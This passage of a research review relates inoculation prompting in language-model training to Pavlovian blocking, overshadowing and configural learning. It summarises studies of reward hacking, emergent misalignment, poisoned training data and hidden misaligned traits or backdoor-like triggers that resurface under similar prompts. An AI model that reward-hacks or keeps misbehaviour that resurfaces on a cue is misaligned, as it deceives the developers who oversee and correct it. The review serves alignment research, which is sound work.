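The first two studies used only supervised fine-tuning. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported using the method in reinforcement learning on the company's own training environments. In this kind of training, some models learn to earn a high score without doing the intended task (reward hacking) and then misbehave more broadly. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation prompting reduced this broader misalignment by 75–90%.

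*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used the method in high-risk parts of training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. It also cites a 2026 study by Wong and colleagues in which the method gave only partial protection against reward hacking itself.

Alex Mallen, a member of Wichers and colleagues' team, has noted that general prompts work well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, whereas supervised fine-tuning needs prompts that describe the misbehaviour quite specifically. This may be because a vague prompt does not make the pre-written responses used in supervised fine-tuning much more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to the prompt, so the prompted model was already fairly likely to produce any cheating that earns reward.

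A prompt that permits cheating can lead the model to try it more often, and the extra cheating then earns reward. A method called recontextualization is meant to avoid this by generating responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then training on them under a prompt that permits it.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compares ordinary inoculation prompting with a version that teaches the model the meaning of a new word at an earlier training stage and later uses that word as the prompt. Ordinary prompts worked better in reinforcement learning meant to improve instruction-following without causing misalignment. Both methods steadily improved instruction-following, but when the researchers added a set of instructions to every test prompt, misalignment rose appreciably in models trained with the new word and hardly at all in those trained with ordinary prompts.

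#### Preventing a bad habit doesn't teach a good one

*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* re-examines the greatest-common-divisor task with a rebuilt test that models cannot pass by using shortcuts. To pass, a model must reject the user's wrong answer and give the right one, which inoculated models rarely did.

Blocking probably would not teach a model to correct users. In Wichers and colleagues' original data, the user's answer was always correct, so no example showed the model correcting anyone. A prompt that accounts for the agreement can stop the model from learning to agree more, but the remaining error contains no information about how to disagree. In contrast, each example in the data with maths answers in capitalised Spanish still contained a second habit for the model to learn.

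An inoculated model may also keep the unwanted trait in a hidden form. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts resembling the inoculation prompt can bring the trait back.

### Alice and Bob

Ordinary inoculation prompts work because of associations the model learned in pretraining, which the experimenter does not control. Tan and colleagues instead created the association themselves, in a two-phase experiment like Kamin's.

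The first phase fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of three kinds of example. The answers were in capital letters when the system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) was "You are Alice.", in Spanish when it was "You are Bob.", and in ordinary English when it was "You are a helpful assistant." Neither name is obviously connected with its trait, so the model must have learned any association mainly from this training.

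In the second phase, every answer was both in Spanish and in capitals. One copy of the model received these examples with the Alice prompt and another with the Bob prompt. If the first phase causes blocking, the Alice copy should learn Spanish but not capitals, and the Bob copy should learn capitals but not Spanish.

| | Kamin's rats | The Bob copy |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | Noise, then shock | "You are Bob.", then Spanish |
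| Second phase | Noise and light, then shock | "You are Bob.", then Spanish in capitals |
| Test | Light alone | A neutral prompt |
| Result expected from blocking | Little fear | Little Spanish |

Tan and colleagues tested the models under a neutral prompt and compared the results with those for direct prompts such as "You always speak in Spanish." They measured the log-probability of short answers that showed only one trait, either English in capitals or Spanish without capitals. A log-probability near 0 means the model is almost certain to give that answer.

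The Bob prompt worked about as well as the direct prompt for Spanish. The model came to favour English in capitals, so it had learned the trait that Bob did not predict. The Alice prompt worked only partly, and had a weaker effect than the direct prompt about capitals. It made Spanish without capitals more likely, but the average log-probability levelled off at about −5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.7%.

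The two copies act as controls for each other. They started with the same weights and trained on the same answers, under prompts of the same form, but each shifted towards the trait that its own persona did not predict. A general effect of adding any fixed prompt could not produce opposite shifts. Tan and colleagues also report that such prompts work after the first phase but not before it.

The weaker result for Alice has no settled explanation. The first phase may have linked Alice to capitals less strongly than it linked Bob to Spanish. If so, the blocking account predicts this difference. A developer could check by measuring how reliably each persona produced its trait just before the second phase. Varying the number of first-phase examples would be a better test, because the formula for the blocking index predicts how blocking should grow with that number.

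### Training the predictor separately

Two later methods also give a predictor its power in a separate first phase, and both include comparisons that Tan and colleagues' experiment lacks.

#### A new word

Africa and Holmes added an invented token to the vocabularies of three language models. They taught each model what the token meant using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without an unwanted trait, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, training only the token's own parameters and freezing the rest of the model. They then used the token as the inoculation prompt in fine-tuning and removed it before testing.

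For comparison, they skipped the first phase and used a token with no special meaning. They also gave an ordinary English prompt extra training on the same pairs. The table shows leakage, the strength of the unwanted trait under prompts that did not request it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures are averages over sports and financial advice in all three models:

| Inoculation prompt | Without a first phase | With a first phase |
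|---|---|---|
| English sentence | 0.126 | 0.123 |
| New token | 0.152 | 0.129 |

The first phase made the new token somewhat more effective, as blocking predicts, but the improvement was clear in only three of the six combinations of task and model. It barely changed how effective the English prompt was. This is surprising, because in one model the extra training greatly strengthened the link between that prompt and misalignment, so that the prompt made more than 70% of the model's answers misaligned before the model had seen any harmful fine-tuning examples.

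The design of the second phase may explain why the first phase mattered so little. Half of the fine-tuning examples showed only good behaviour and did not include the inoculation prompt, so the prompt distinguished the bad examples from the good ones. Under the Rescorla-Wagner equation, enough training of this kind gives the prompt all the associative strength for the trait and leaves the general tendency at zero, whatever the prompt's initial strength. Omitting the good examples would make the experiment a more sensitive test of blocking.

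#### A temporary adapter

Riché and colleagues used a temporary set of weights as the predictor. They trained one set of LoRA matrices, called an adapter, to produce only the unwanted trait. They then froze it, trained a second adapter on examples that showed both the wanted and the unwanted trait, and discarded the first. This closely resembles the bias-only method of 2019, except that the predictor works inside the model.

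The initial training loss was lower with the first adapter attached, which suggests the adapter accounted for part of the target. A random adapter of the same size gave about the same results as no inoculation. An adapter trained on text from a different source worked about as well as one trained on text matching the main task.

An adapter can also keep a model from reliably learning an ability that no prompt can elicit. In one experiment, the training answers were in French, encoded with a cipher that shifted each letter. The model could not write in this cipher on request, so an inoculation prompt did not help it predict the encoded answers and failed to prevent it from learning the cipher. When trained with an adapter that had already learned the cipher, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, although this training included no unencoded French.

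Across nine experiments, the simplest adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits but also weakened the wanted ones more than a prompt did. Versions that learned when to reduce the adapter's influence kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed less of the unwanted one. Adapters did better than prompts on average, but the results were too uncertain to show by how much.

### Reward as a sum of concepts

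Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, put these methods into a common mathematical framework. They start from a standard form of training that maximises a reward while penalising the model for moving far from its original behaviour. The ideal result is:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Here r is the reward for the response and β sets the strength of the penalty. Training thus increases a response's probability more when its reward is higher.

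The reward is one number, but several properties of a response may contribute to it. Bhalla and colleagues write it as a sum over concepts:

r = log c₁ + log c₂ + log c₃ + …

Each c measures how strongly the response shows one concept, such as accuracy, politeness or flattery. If flattery happens to accompany the responses people prefer, it has its own term in the sum, and training increases it along with the other concepts. The sum is valid only if the concepts are statistically independent.

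A prompt that requests flattery makes flattering responses more likely before training. Let A be this increase for a given response:

A = log(probability with the prompt) − log(probability without it)

If training then teaches the model to match a fixed set of responses under that prompt, the reward that remains for it to learn from is:

residual reward = r − βA

This is the framework's counterpart to the prediction error. The prompt accounts for βA of the reward, so the model has to learn only the rest.

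#### A numerical example

Suppose a model answers in Spanish 1% of the time and in capital letters 1% of the time, while 95% of the training answers are in Spanish and 95% are in capital letters. Before training, a prompt about Spanish raises the rate of Spanish answers to 80% but doesn't change the rate of answers in capitals.

The changes are easiest to measure in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. With β set to 1, a difference in reward produces an equal change in log-odds. A rate of 1% has log-odds of −4.60, 80% has 1.39 and 95% has 2.94. With the prompt, training therefore has to raise the log-odds from 1.39 to 2.94, an increase of about 1.56 when calculated from the unrounded values.

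| Trait | Rate with the prompt, before training | Change left to learn | Rate without the prompt, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, no inoculation | 1% | 7.54 | 95% |
| Spanish, inoculated | 80% | 1.56 | 4.6% |
| Capitals | 1% | 7.54 | 95% |

The last column assumes that everything the model learns with the prompt present still applies when the prompt is absent. The small remaining change raises the rate of Spanish from 1% to 4.6%, while the rate of capitals reaches the full 95%. If some of the learning depends on the prompt being present, both rates will be lower.

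A stronger prompt that raised Spanish use to 99% would push it above the rate in the training data. The change left to learn would then be −1.65, and the model would end up using Spanish only 0.2% of the time, less than before training. This is the effect the forum comment described.

### Steering, reward shaping and filtering

Bhalla and colleagues treat inoculation prompting as one of four ways to remove a concept from what the model learns:

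| Method | What the developer changes | Counterpart in conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | Adds a prompt that predicts the trait | An extra cue |
| Preventative steering | Adds a signal for the trait to the network's internal activity | An extra cue that acts inside the learner |
| Reward shaping | Subtracts a score for the trait from the reward | A smaller outcome |
| Data filtering | Removes examples or words that show the trait | Fewer trials with the outcome |

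Only the methods that add a cue resemble blocking. Reward shaping and filtering change the outcome, so they would work even if the learner's cues did not compete.

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced preventative steering in 2025. They found a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponded to an unwanted trait, pushed the activity in that direction during fine-tuning, and stopped afterwards. Wichers and colleagues regard this as a variant of inoculation prompting. Preventative steering worked where prompting failed in two of the three experiments in which Riché and colleagues used traits that prompts could not elicit.

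Steering can become less effective during training, as Bhalla and colleagues found when they trained a model with a steering signal for refusal. Similarly, in conditioning, a blocking cue that weakens during the second phase leaves more prediction error to drive learning about other cues. The researchers got better results by steering the responses that the training data marked as worse, where the signal could account for a preference they did not want the model to learn.

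Reward shaping replaces the reward r with r − λs, where s is a score for the trait and λ is a weight the developer chooses. (This λ is unrelated to the λ in the Rescorla-Wagner equation.) A large enough weight can make the model less likely to show the trait than it was before training. Filtering alone cannot do this, because it can only remove reward already in the data.

#### A test with poisoned data

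To compare the methods, Bhalla and colleagues inserted unwanted traits into the training data of Llama-3.1-8B. They rewrote the responses to 5% of the prompts used for supervised fine-tuning. In the next stage, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, they replaced 5% of the pairs with ones in which only the better response showed the trait.

The five traits were cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoidance of conflict, and a habit of mentioning goblins. This small amount of poisoned data was enough to teach the model all five. On one set of test prompts, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses.

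All four methods substantially reduced the traits compared with training on the poisoned data alone, though by varying amounts. Filtering, which removed individual words or parts of words, was less reliable for traits such as cheerfulness that are spread over a whole response. The goblin habit was easier to filter because it depends on particular words.

#### Results on ordinary training data

The methods were less consistent on problems that Bhalla and colleagues found in the original data. The second training stage had made the model use more bold text, emoji, tables and other formatting. Reward shaping and filtering were best at reducing this formatting, but trying to remove one kind usually reduced the others too. The independence assumption fails here because the styles tend to occur together.

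The same data also weakened the models' refusal of harmful requests. Reward shaping was the most consistent remedy in models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Bhalla and colleagues left inoculation prompting out of this comparison because it had not produced consistent improvements.

They also tried to prevent four narrower problems, including flattery in answers about physics and invented links to sensitive resources. The best method reduced each problem on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the invented links. Explaining a trait in advance therefore seems to work best when the trait is easy to separate from everything else the model is learning.

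### How close is this to blocking?

Inoculation most closely resembles blocking in that what the learner acquires depends on the residual, the difference between the outcome and a prediction that already includes the added cue. The match is exact for a linear model with squared error. If a frozen predictor supplies a fraction V of the target, the rest of the model learns only 1 − V, compared with 1 in a control without the predictor, so the blocking index is V. Kamin's design gives the same index even though the noise keeps gaining strength in the second phase, because the control learner also divides its error between two cues.

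Language models differ from this simple case because a prompt is an instruction as well as a cue. A rat learns what a noise signals from a few pairings with shock, whereas "You are a malicious, evil assistant" draws on what the model learned about malice in pretraining, so the prompt can affect situations it was never paired with. This makes inoculation prompts convenient, but their effects are hard to predict from their wording. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, prompts that mentioned malice prevented emergent misalignment better than prompts that mentioned only evil.

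Inoculation also differs from blocking in what it suppresses. Kamin's blocked cue was a light that he could switch on and off. Inoculation targets the model's general tendency to show a trait, which is present with every prompt. The nearest equivalent in an animal experiment is the chamber where the animal receives the shocks. The Rescorla-Wagner equation treats the chamber as a cue that is always present, and it predicts that rats will fear the chamber less if a tone precedes each shock than if the shocks come without warning. An inoculation prompt acts like the tone, and an ordinary conversation is like returning to the chamber without the tone.

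## Separate cues or a single combined cue

An inoculated model answers users without the prompt that accompanied its training examples. Its unwanted trait may be weak because the prompt competed with the model's general tendency during training, or because the input now differs from training. Psychologists call the second effect generalisation decrement, meaning that an animal responds less at test because the test differs from training. The Rescorla-Wagner equation does not produce this effect, because it gives each cue its own strength and adds the strengths up. In 1987 John Pearce proposed a model in which the animal instead learns about the whole pattern of cues.

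### Pearce's configural model

In Pearce's model, a noise and a light presented together activate a single internal unit, called a configural unit, and the animal links that unit to the outcome. The light alone activates the same unit only partly. Melchers, in *Asymptotic Predictions of the Pearce-Model for Negative Patterning*, writes the response to a pattern i as:

Vᵢ = Eᵢ + Σ SᵢⱼEⱼ

Eᵢ is the strength of the pattern's own unit. The sum adds what carries over from every other pattern j the animal has learned about, in proportion to its similarity, Sᵢⱼ:

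Sᵢⱼ = (N_c/Nᵢ) × (N_c/Nⱼ)

Nᵢ and Nⱼ are the numbers of elements in the two patterns, and N_c is the number they share. The similarity between one cue and a pair that contains it is therefore 1/1 × 1/2, or 0.5. Each trial changes only the unit for the pattern that was present, in proportion to the prediction error, λ − Vᵢ.

Let A be the noise, X the light and λ equal to 1. Training with both cues together raises the associative strength of the AX unit to 1, so X alone evokes 0.5. X evokes less than it would if it had been trained alone because it is only half of the pattern the animal learned about, not because A competed with it.

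In a blocking experiment, the first phase raises the associative strength of A's unit to 1. When X joins A, the pair activates A's unit only halfway, which leaves an error of 0.5. The unit for AX then grows to 0.5, which removes the error. X alone activates the AX unit halfway, so it evokes a response of 0.25.

| Training | Response to X, Rescorla-Wagner | Response to X, Pearce |
|---|---|---|
| X alone | 1 | 1 |
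| A and X together | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A alone, then A and X together | 0 | 0.25 |

The blocking index is therefore 1 under the Rescorla-Wagner equation and 0.5 under Pearce's model. Animals in Pearce's model also learn from a shared error, so blocking is still partly a failure to learn.

The two models predict the same final amount of overshadowing, even when one cue is more salient, so that amount cannot show which model is right. For example, if the more salient cue has four elements and the other has one, their similarities to the compound are 0.8 and 0.2. The Rescorla-Wagner equation gives the same final strengths to cues whose learning rates are in a 4:1 ratio.

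The first compound trial is a better test of the two models. Under the Rescorla-Wagner equation, a cue gains as much associative strength from that trial as it would have gained alone. Under Pearce's model, the cue then evokes only half the response it would have evoked if trained alone. Mackintosh (1971) and James and Wagner (1980) found overshadowing after a single trial. This favours Pearce's model, although a change in attention could also explain it.

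Pearce's model also predicts that fear should halve when the light first joins the noise. Kamin's rats did lose some fear then. Judging by their median suppression ratios, they went from pressing the bar at about 2% of their usual rate to about 18%. They lost much less than half of their suppression, which fits the prediction only if half the normal fear is enough to stop most pressing.

### What addition cannot learn

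In negative patterning, food follows A alone and B alone but not the two together. Animals can learn this, but a purely additive learner cannot, because strengths of 1 for A and 1 for B add up to 2 for the pair, which should be 0. The least-squares fit gives each cue a strength of 1/3, so the learner responds twice as much to the unrewarded pair as to either cue alone. Adding a constant background cue does not solve the problem if the background alone also goes unrewarded, as it does between trials.

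Melchers works out the solution in Pearce's model. With λ set to 1, the units for A and B each reach 2, and the unit for the pair reaches −2. A alone then evokes 2 − 1 = 1, and the pair evokes −2 + 1 + 1 = 0.

However, an additive learner can also succeed if the pair supplies an extra cue of its own, as Wagner and Rescorla suggested in 1972. That cue needs a strength of −2. A network with a hidden layer can build it:

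output = a + b − 2 × max(0, a + b − 1)

Here a and b are 1 when the cues are present and 0 when absent, so the last term is zero unless both cues are present. Success at negative patterning therefore shows that a learner can represent combinations, but not that it stores every compound as a single pattern.

It is also unclear what counts as a separate cue. *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* notes that psychologists never really settled which percepts are simple enough to be "elemental". In a language model, the element might be a word, a phrase or the meaning of a whole instruction. The same learner may also switch between treating cues separately and treating them as a combination. Byrom and Murphy (2014), in *Sampling Capacity Underlies Individual Differences in Human Associative Learning*, found that people who attend more to wholes than to parts do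 better at negative patterning. People first trained to attend to wholes also did well.

#### Combinations can survive later training

The two models make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter retrains one cue from a combination. In 1991 Pearce and Wilson trained animals to expect food after cue A alone but not after A and B together. They then paired B alone with food before returning to the original task.

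In the Rescorla-Wagner equation, B has a strength of −1 after the first stage and 1 after the second, so the pair should evoke a response of 2, twice as much as A. In Pearce's model, the unit for the pair keeps its negative strength through the second stage, so the pair should evoke only 0.67. The animals did not respond more to the pair than to A, and they kept much of what they had first learned.

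Similarly, training a language model on ordinary requests may not undo what it has learned about a combination of request and context. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When a system prompt asked for the answers as Python strings, a format that resembles the code examples, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times as high but still only 0.41%, so the later training had removed most of the misalignment in this context too.

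### Prompts with no relevant meaning

Generalisation decrement suggests a different explanation of inoculation, in which the model stores a trait together with the training prompt. Removing any training prompt should then weaken every trait the model learned with it. If the prompt instead works by blocking, it should suppress only the traits it already predicts.

In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) tested this by repeating and extending seven set-ups from the two papers that introduced inoculation prompting. Each set-up had a wanted trait and an unwanted one. They trained models with a fixed inoculation prompt, with many rephrasings of that prompt (thousands, where the dataset was large enough), or with an irrelevant prompt such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." They checked that the irrelevant prompts did not elicit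 the traits before training.

Their term for the alternative to true inoculation is conditionalisation, in which a model learns to show a trait mainly when some pattern from the training prompts is present. The table gives their verdicts on how strongly each set-up showed the signs of it:

| Set-up | Irrelevant prompts suppressed traits | Fixed inoculation prompt also reduced the wanted trait | Rephrasing restored the wanted trait |
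|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of writing styles | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | No | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Reward hacking | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Coding problems | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Persuasive Reddit replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

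The first set-up used about 10,000 examples to teach pairs of styles, such as French and playfulness. Irrelevant prompts partly or fully suppressed some of the styles. A fixed request for playfulness suppressed the French as well. Replacing it with thousands of rephrasings restored most of the French but increased playfulness only slightly.

Rephrasing rarely worked as well in other settings. It often brought back the unwanted trait along with the wanted one, and with insecure code it eliminated the reduction in emergent misalignment.

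Spanish and capitals were the exception among the irrelevant prompts. Models trained with these prompts showed both traits more strongly in unrelated conversations. On maths questions like those used in training, both traits were close to their maximum anyway. Changing the prompt therefore does not always weaken what a model has learned, and cannot by itself explain the selective effect that Tan and colleagues found with the same two traits.

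The clearest sign of generalisation decrement came from models trained without an inoculation prompt. Riché and Warncke trained some Qwen models on insecure code with their default system prompt, then tested them with "You are a helpful assistant." These models showed significantly less emergent misalignment than models trained and tested with the second prompt. Neither prompt requests misbehaviour, so neither would have elicited much of the trait before training.

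#### How far to trust the results

Each data point comes from a single training run, and the models were weaker than some of those in the original experiments. In the persuasion set-up, the untrained model scored about 0.32, compared with about 0.08 in the original paper. The Reddit replies used for training scored only 0.17–0.18, so fine-tuning made the model less persuasive instead of more.

Some prompts also asked for exactly the behaviour in the training data, such as writing insecure code. Training can then reduce the loss only slightly, so the model learns hardly anything. Riché and Warncke regard this as a failure of training rather than as inoculation. In Rescorla-Wagner terms it is still blocking, but the prompt predicts the whole target, so it blocks the wanted trait too.

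They conclude that conditionalisation accounts for part of the effect of inoculation in at least some cases, but they cannot say how much. They still think the method mainly involves true inoculation when it works well.

#### Overshadowing predicts much of this too

An irrelevant prompt can also suppress traits by overshadowing the model's general tendency to show them. If the two are equally salient, each ends with an associative strength of 0.5, the same value Pearce's model gives.

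Rephrasing does not separate the explanations either, because both models predict that it restores traits. Suppose training uses n different prompts equally often, and each counts as a new cue. The Rescorla-Wagner equation leaves the general tendency at n/(n + 1), as with the features shared between training environments. In Pearce's model, the response without any prompt is 2n/(n + 3). With one prompt both formulas give 0.5, and with ten they give 0.91 and 1.54. Pearce's model therefore predicts that traits can become stronger without a prompt than they were during training, but this would not show in a trait already near its maximum.

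### Competitor or gate?

A prompt might also signal to a model when to show a trait. Psychologists call a cue with this role an occasion setter. Suppose a rat gets food after a tone only if a light has come on shortly before. The rat could learn that the light itself predicts food, or that the light signals when the tone predicts food.

Presenting the light repeatedly without food distinguishes a simple predictor of food from an occasion setter. A simple predictor loses its effect, but Bonardi, Bartle and Jennings (2012), in *US specificity of occasion setting*, note that an occasion setter continues to control the response to the tone. They also describe a task in which food follows sound x but not sound y when light A is presented, and sound y but not sound x when light B is presented. Each light and each sound is paired with food equally often. A learner that only adds the strengths of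 the individual cues cannot solve this task, because the two rewarded combinations have the same total strength as the two unrewarded ones.

Pearce's model can solve the task by learning each combination of cues as a pattern. Melchers calculates that in a task with the same structure, the units for the rewarded pairs end with an associative strength of 1.33 and those for the unrewarded pairs with −0.67. Success on such a task therefore cannot show whether an animal uses the light as a gate or has learned each combination as a pattern.

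To test between these explanations, Bonardi and colleagues trained 16 rats with two lights. One light signaled that a certain sound would bring sugar, and the other that a different sound would bring oil. The rats also learned, without any light, that one new sound brought sugar and another brought oil. The researchers then presented the lights before the new sounds. If a light acts on the link between a sound and a particular food, it should help most with a new sound that predicts the same food. Pearce's units contain no information about the food, so his model predicts no difference.

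The first two tests found no difference. In one block, for example, the rates were 10.7 and 10.3 responses per minute. A third test found more responding when the foods matched (p = 0.023). This supports the idea of a gate, but a configural model that includes the outcome in each pattern could also explain it. In later experiments, the group replaced the light instead of the sound, using lights that had simply been paired with the foods. Matching the foods then made no difference, which suggests that the two kinds of cue have different roles.

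#### When a gate should form

Occasion setting develops when the other cue is ambiguous, according to *Ambiguity drives higher-order Pavlovian learning*. Fraser and Holland (2019), in *Occasion setting*, add that it is also more likely when the interval between the cues is longer, when the gap between them is empty, and when they engage different senses.

In ordinary inoculation, every fine-tuning example contains both the prompt and the unwanted trait, so the data are unambiguous. The model has little reason to learn a gate that limits the trait to prompted cases, although its different behaviour without the prompt before fine-tuning might supply the contrast. Developers can add this contrast to the data by including good examples without the prompt, as Africa and Holmes did.

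Dubiński and colleagues built this kind of contrast into a set of recipes in which every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and all the others were safe. When fish recipes made up 20% of the set, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Addition is enough to explain this apparent gate, because the fish theme could gain all the strength for misbehaviour while the general tendency stays at zero. Leising, Nerz and colleagues, in *Are You Studying Occasion Setting?*, define an occasion setter as a cue whose control over another cue's effect does not depend on any direct effect of its own. A developer could test for this by training the model to behave well on many unrelated requests about fish. If the fish theme still triggered misbehaviour in the original kind of request,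 the model would have learned either a gate or a set of combinations.

#### Prompts that bring a trait back

Dubiński and colleagues also tested the effect of restoring an inoculation prompt after training. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The system prompt during training was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without this prompt, most of the inoculated models never or almost never gave their name as Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. Restoring the prompt raised the inoculated models' rate to close to 100%.

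Other prompts also brought the persona back, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The same prompts had no consistent effect on models trained without inoculation, so their influence probably came from fine-tuning rather than from what they already meant to the model. Shared wording seems to have mattered more than meaning, as one would expect if each word counted as an element in Pearce's formula. But results varied widely between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, only prompts with very similar wording brought the persona back.

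These experiments also qualify the earlier finding that models do not become broadly misaligned when users in the training data request insecure code for teaching purposes. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when questions resembled those requests, and almost never otherwise. The corresponding rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

The effect depends partly on how well the prompt already predicts the training data. When GPT-4.1 learned from false trivia answers that it had written itself under the inoculation prompt, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned once the prompt was restored. The rate was 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. This fits competition, because the model has less to learn when the prompt already makes the answers likely.

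### Conditions that models fail to learn

Sometimes a model learns a behaviour but not the condition attached to it. If developers fine-tune a model on documents introduced by "the following is false", the model often treats their claims as true, an effect called negation neglect. Similarly, a model trained with a backdoor, so that it misbehaves only in response to a secret trigger, may also misbehave without the trigger. Inoculation partly fails in the same way when some of the unwanted trait remains after the prompt is removed.

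In each case, training with the condition has partly the same effect as training without it. The study that described negation neglect also fine-tuned models on misaligned conversations labelled as examples of how an assistant should not behave. These models were less misaligned than those trained without the label, but more misaligned than those trained on good conversations.

Pearce's formula suggests one reason. If a disclaimer is one of 20 equal elements in a document, the document without it has a similarity of 19/19 × 19/20, or 0.95, to the original, so almost everything the model learned carries over. The Rescorla-Wagner equation gives the same figure if all the elements are equally salient.

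Negation neglect is usually strong while inoculation usually works fairly well, which is still puzzling because a disclaimer and an inoculation prompt seem to give the model the same task. Cue competition offers a possible explanation. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" makes malicious answers more likely before training, so it reduces the error. "The following is false" barely helps the model predict which false claim will follow, so most of the error remains and the model learns the claim. A developer could check this by measuring how much each kind of prompt lowers the initial loss.

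Writing "X isn't Y" instead of calling "X is Y" false prevents most negation neglect, and the training target then no longer contains the false claim. The source of a claim may also matter. In small experiments reported on a forum in *gabeorosan's Shortform*, models mostly ignored a statement that a document was false, but they believed the document less when the prompt attributed it to a known fiction author.

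### Telling competition from generalisation decrement

One test is to fine-tune a model without any prompt, then add an irrelevant prompt that does not affect the trait in the original model. Because the added prompt was absent during training, it could not compete then, so the Rescorla-Wagner equation predicts the full response of 1, while Pearce's model predicts 0.5. If the response drops as much as it does when a fixed training prompt is removed, that would suggest that a change of situation is enough to explain both drops.

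A second test gives both models the same change of situation. One model trains with an inoculation prompt and the other with an irrelevant prompt of similar length and form, and both prompts are removed at test. If the unwanted trait is weaker in the first model, the difference comes from what the inoculation prompt predicted. Riché and Warncke recommend irrelevant prompts as baselines for this reason. They also suggest using one system prompt for the baseline, another for the intervention and a third for evaluation, so that every model faces a similar change. This comparison isolates blocking, but it does not show whether the irrelevant prompt suppressed traits by overshadowing them or because its absence changed the situation. Separating those two explanations requires the full set of control groups.

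Testing at the start of training can separate overshadowing from generalisation decrement, because overshadowing takes time to develop, whereas generalisation decrement is present from the first update. An experimenter could fine-tune two copies of a model for a single step on the same examples, one with an irrelevant prompt and one without, and test both without a prompt. If the traits are equally strong in both copies after that step but differ later in training, the irrelevant prompt is competing. If the copy trained with the prompt already has weaker traits after one step, the cause is generalisation decrement.

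## Not learned, or learned and not expressed

A rat that shows little fear of an overshadowed light may have learned little about it. Or it may have learned that the light predicts shock, but something keeps it from showing this at the test. The Rescorla-Wagner equation and the attention models of Mackintosh and of Pearce and Hall all treat cue competition as a failure to learn.

The same question arises for a fine-tuned language model. A trait that the model learned but does not show might appear as soon as the prompt changes, whereas one it never learned cannot appear without new training.

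### The comparator hypothesis

The best-known theory of the second kind is the comparator hypothesis, which Ralph Miller and Louis Matzel described in 1988. In this theory, an animal learns about every cue that occurs close to the outcome, and cues do not compete for a shared prediction error. They compete only at the test, when the animal compares what it knows about them.

Denniston, Savastano and colleagues (2003), in *Cue competition as a retrieval deficit*, describe three links that form when a cue X and a companion A precede a shock:

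- Link 1 connects X to the shock.
- Link 2 connects X to A, because the two occurred together.
- Link 3 connects A to the shock.

At the test, X brings the shock to mind directly through link 1. It also does so indirectly, by bringing A to mind, and the strength of this route is link 2 multiplied by link 3. The stronger the direct route is relative to the indirect one, the more the animal fears X. A simple version of the comparison is a subtraction:

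response to X = link 1 − (link 2 × link 3)

Suppose each link reaches 0.8 when A and X are trained together, and that earlier training with A alone raises link 3 to 1.

| Training | Direct route | Indirect route | Response to X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| A and X together | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.16 |
| A alone, then A and X together | 0.8 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0 |
| A and X together, then A extinguished | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0 = 0 | 0.8 |

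The first three rows reproduce overshadowing and blocking, although X has the same link to the shock in every row. In the last row, extinguishing A should restore the response to X, even though the animal has had no further experience of X. This prediction is distinctive because the strength of an absent cue never changes in the Rescorla-Wagner equation, so X should stay weak.

### Restoring an overshadowed cue

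Matzel, Schachtman and Miller found this recovery in rats in 1985, and Kaufman and Bolles reported a similar result in 1981. Denniston and colleagues repeated the experiment with 48 rats. In eight trials, the rats heard a fairly quiet sound, X, together with a more salient cue, A, and then received a shock. They also received eight pairings of a different compound, B and Y, with shock. Control rats heard X without A.

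The researchers then presented either A or B 216 times without shock. Finally, they played X while the thirsty rats were drinking and measured how long the rats took to drink for another five seconds, since frightened rats take longer.

Among the rats that had extinction with B, those trained with A and X together feared X less than the control rats did, which is ordinary overshadowing. Extinction with A made the overshadowed rats significantly more afraid of X. Both groups had the same amount of extinction, so the recovery depended on weakening A, the cue that had been trained with X.

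A second experiment tested whether X could also make another cue frightening. The researchers played a new tone followed by X, with no shock. The rats came to fear the tone strongly if A had undergone extinction beforehand, but only weakly if B had.

In the most informative experiment, which concerned timing, the researchers overshadowed X with A, then trained X together with a new cue, Y. As expected of a weak cue, X did not block Y. But when they extinguished A after this training, the rats' response to Y also fell. If X had been weak while Y was being trained, Y should have gained a strong link to the outcome, and extinguishing A later should not have hidden that link.

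Recovery can occur without extinction. In *Reminder-induced recovery of associations to an overshadowed stimulus*, a tone overshadowed a flashing light. Merely presenting the light outside the training chamber before the test made rats more afraid of it.

#### Conflicting results for blocking

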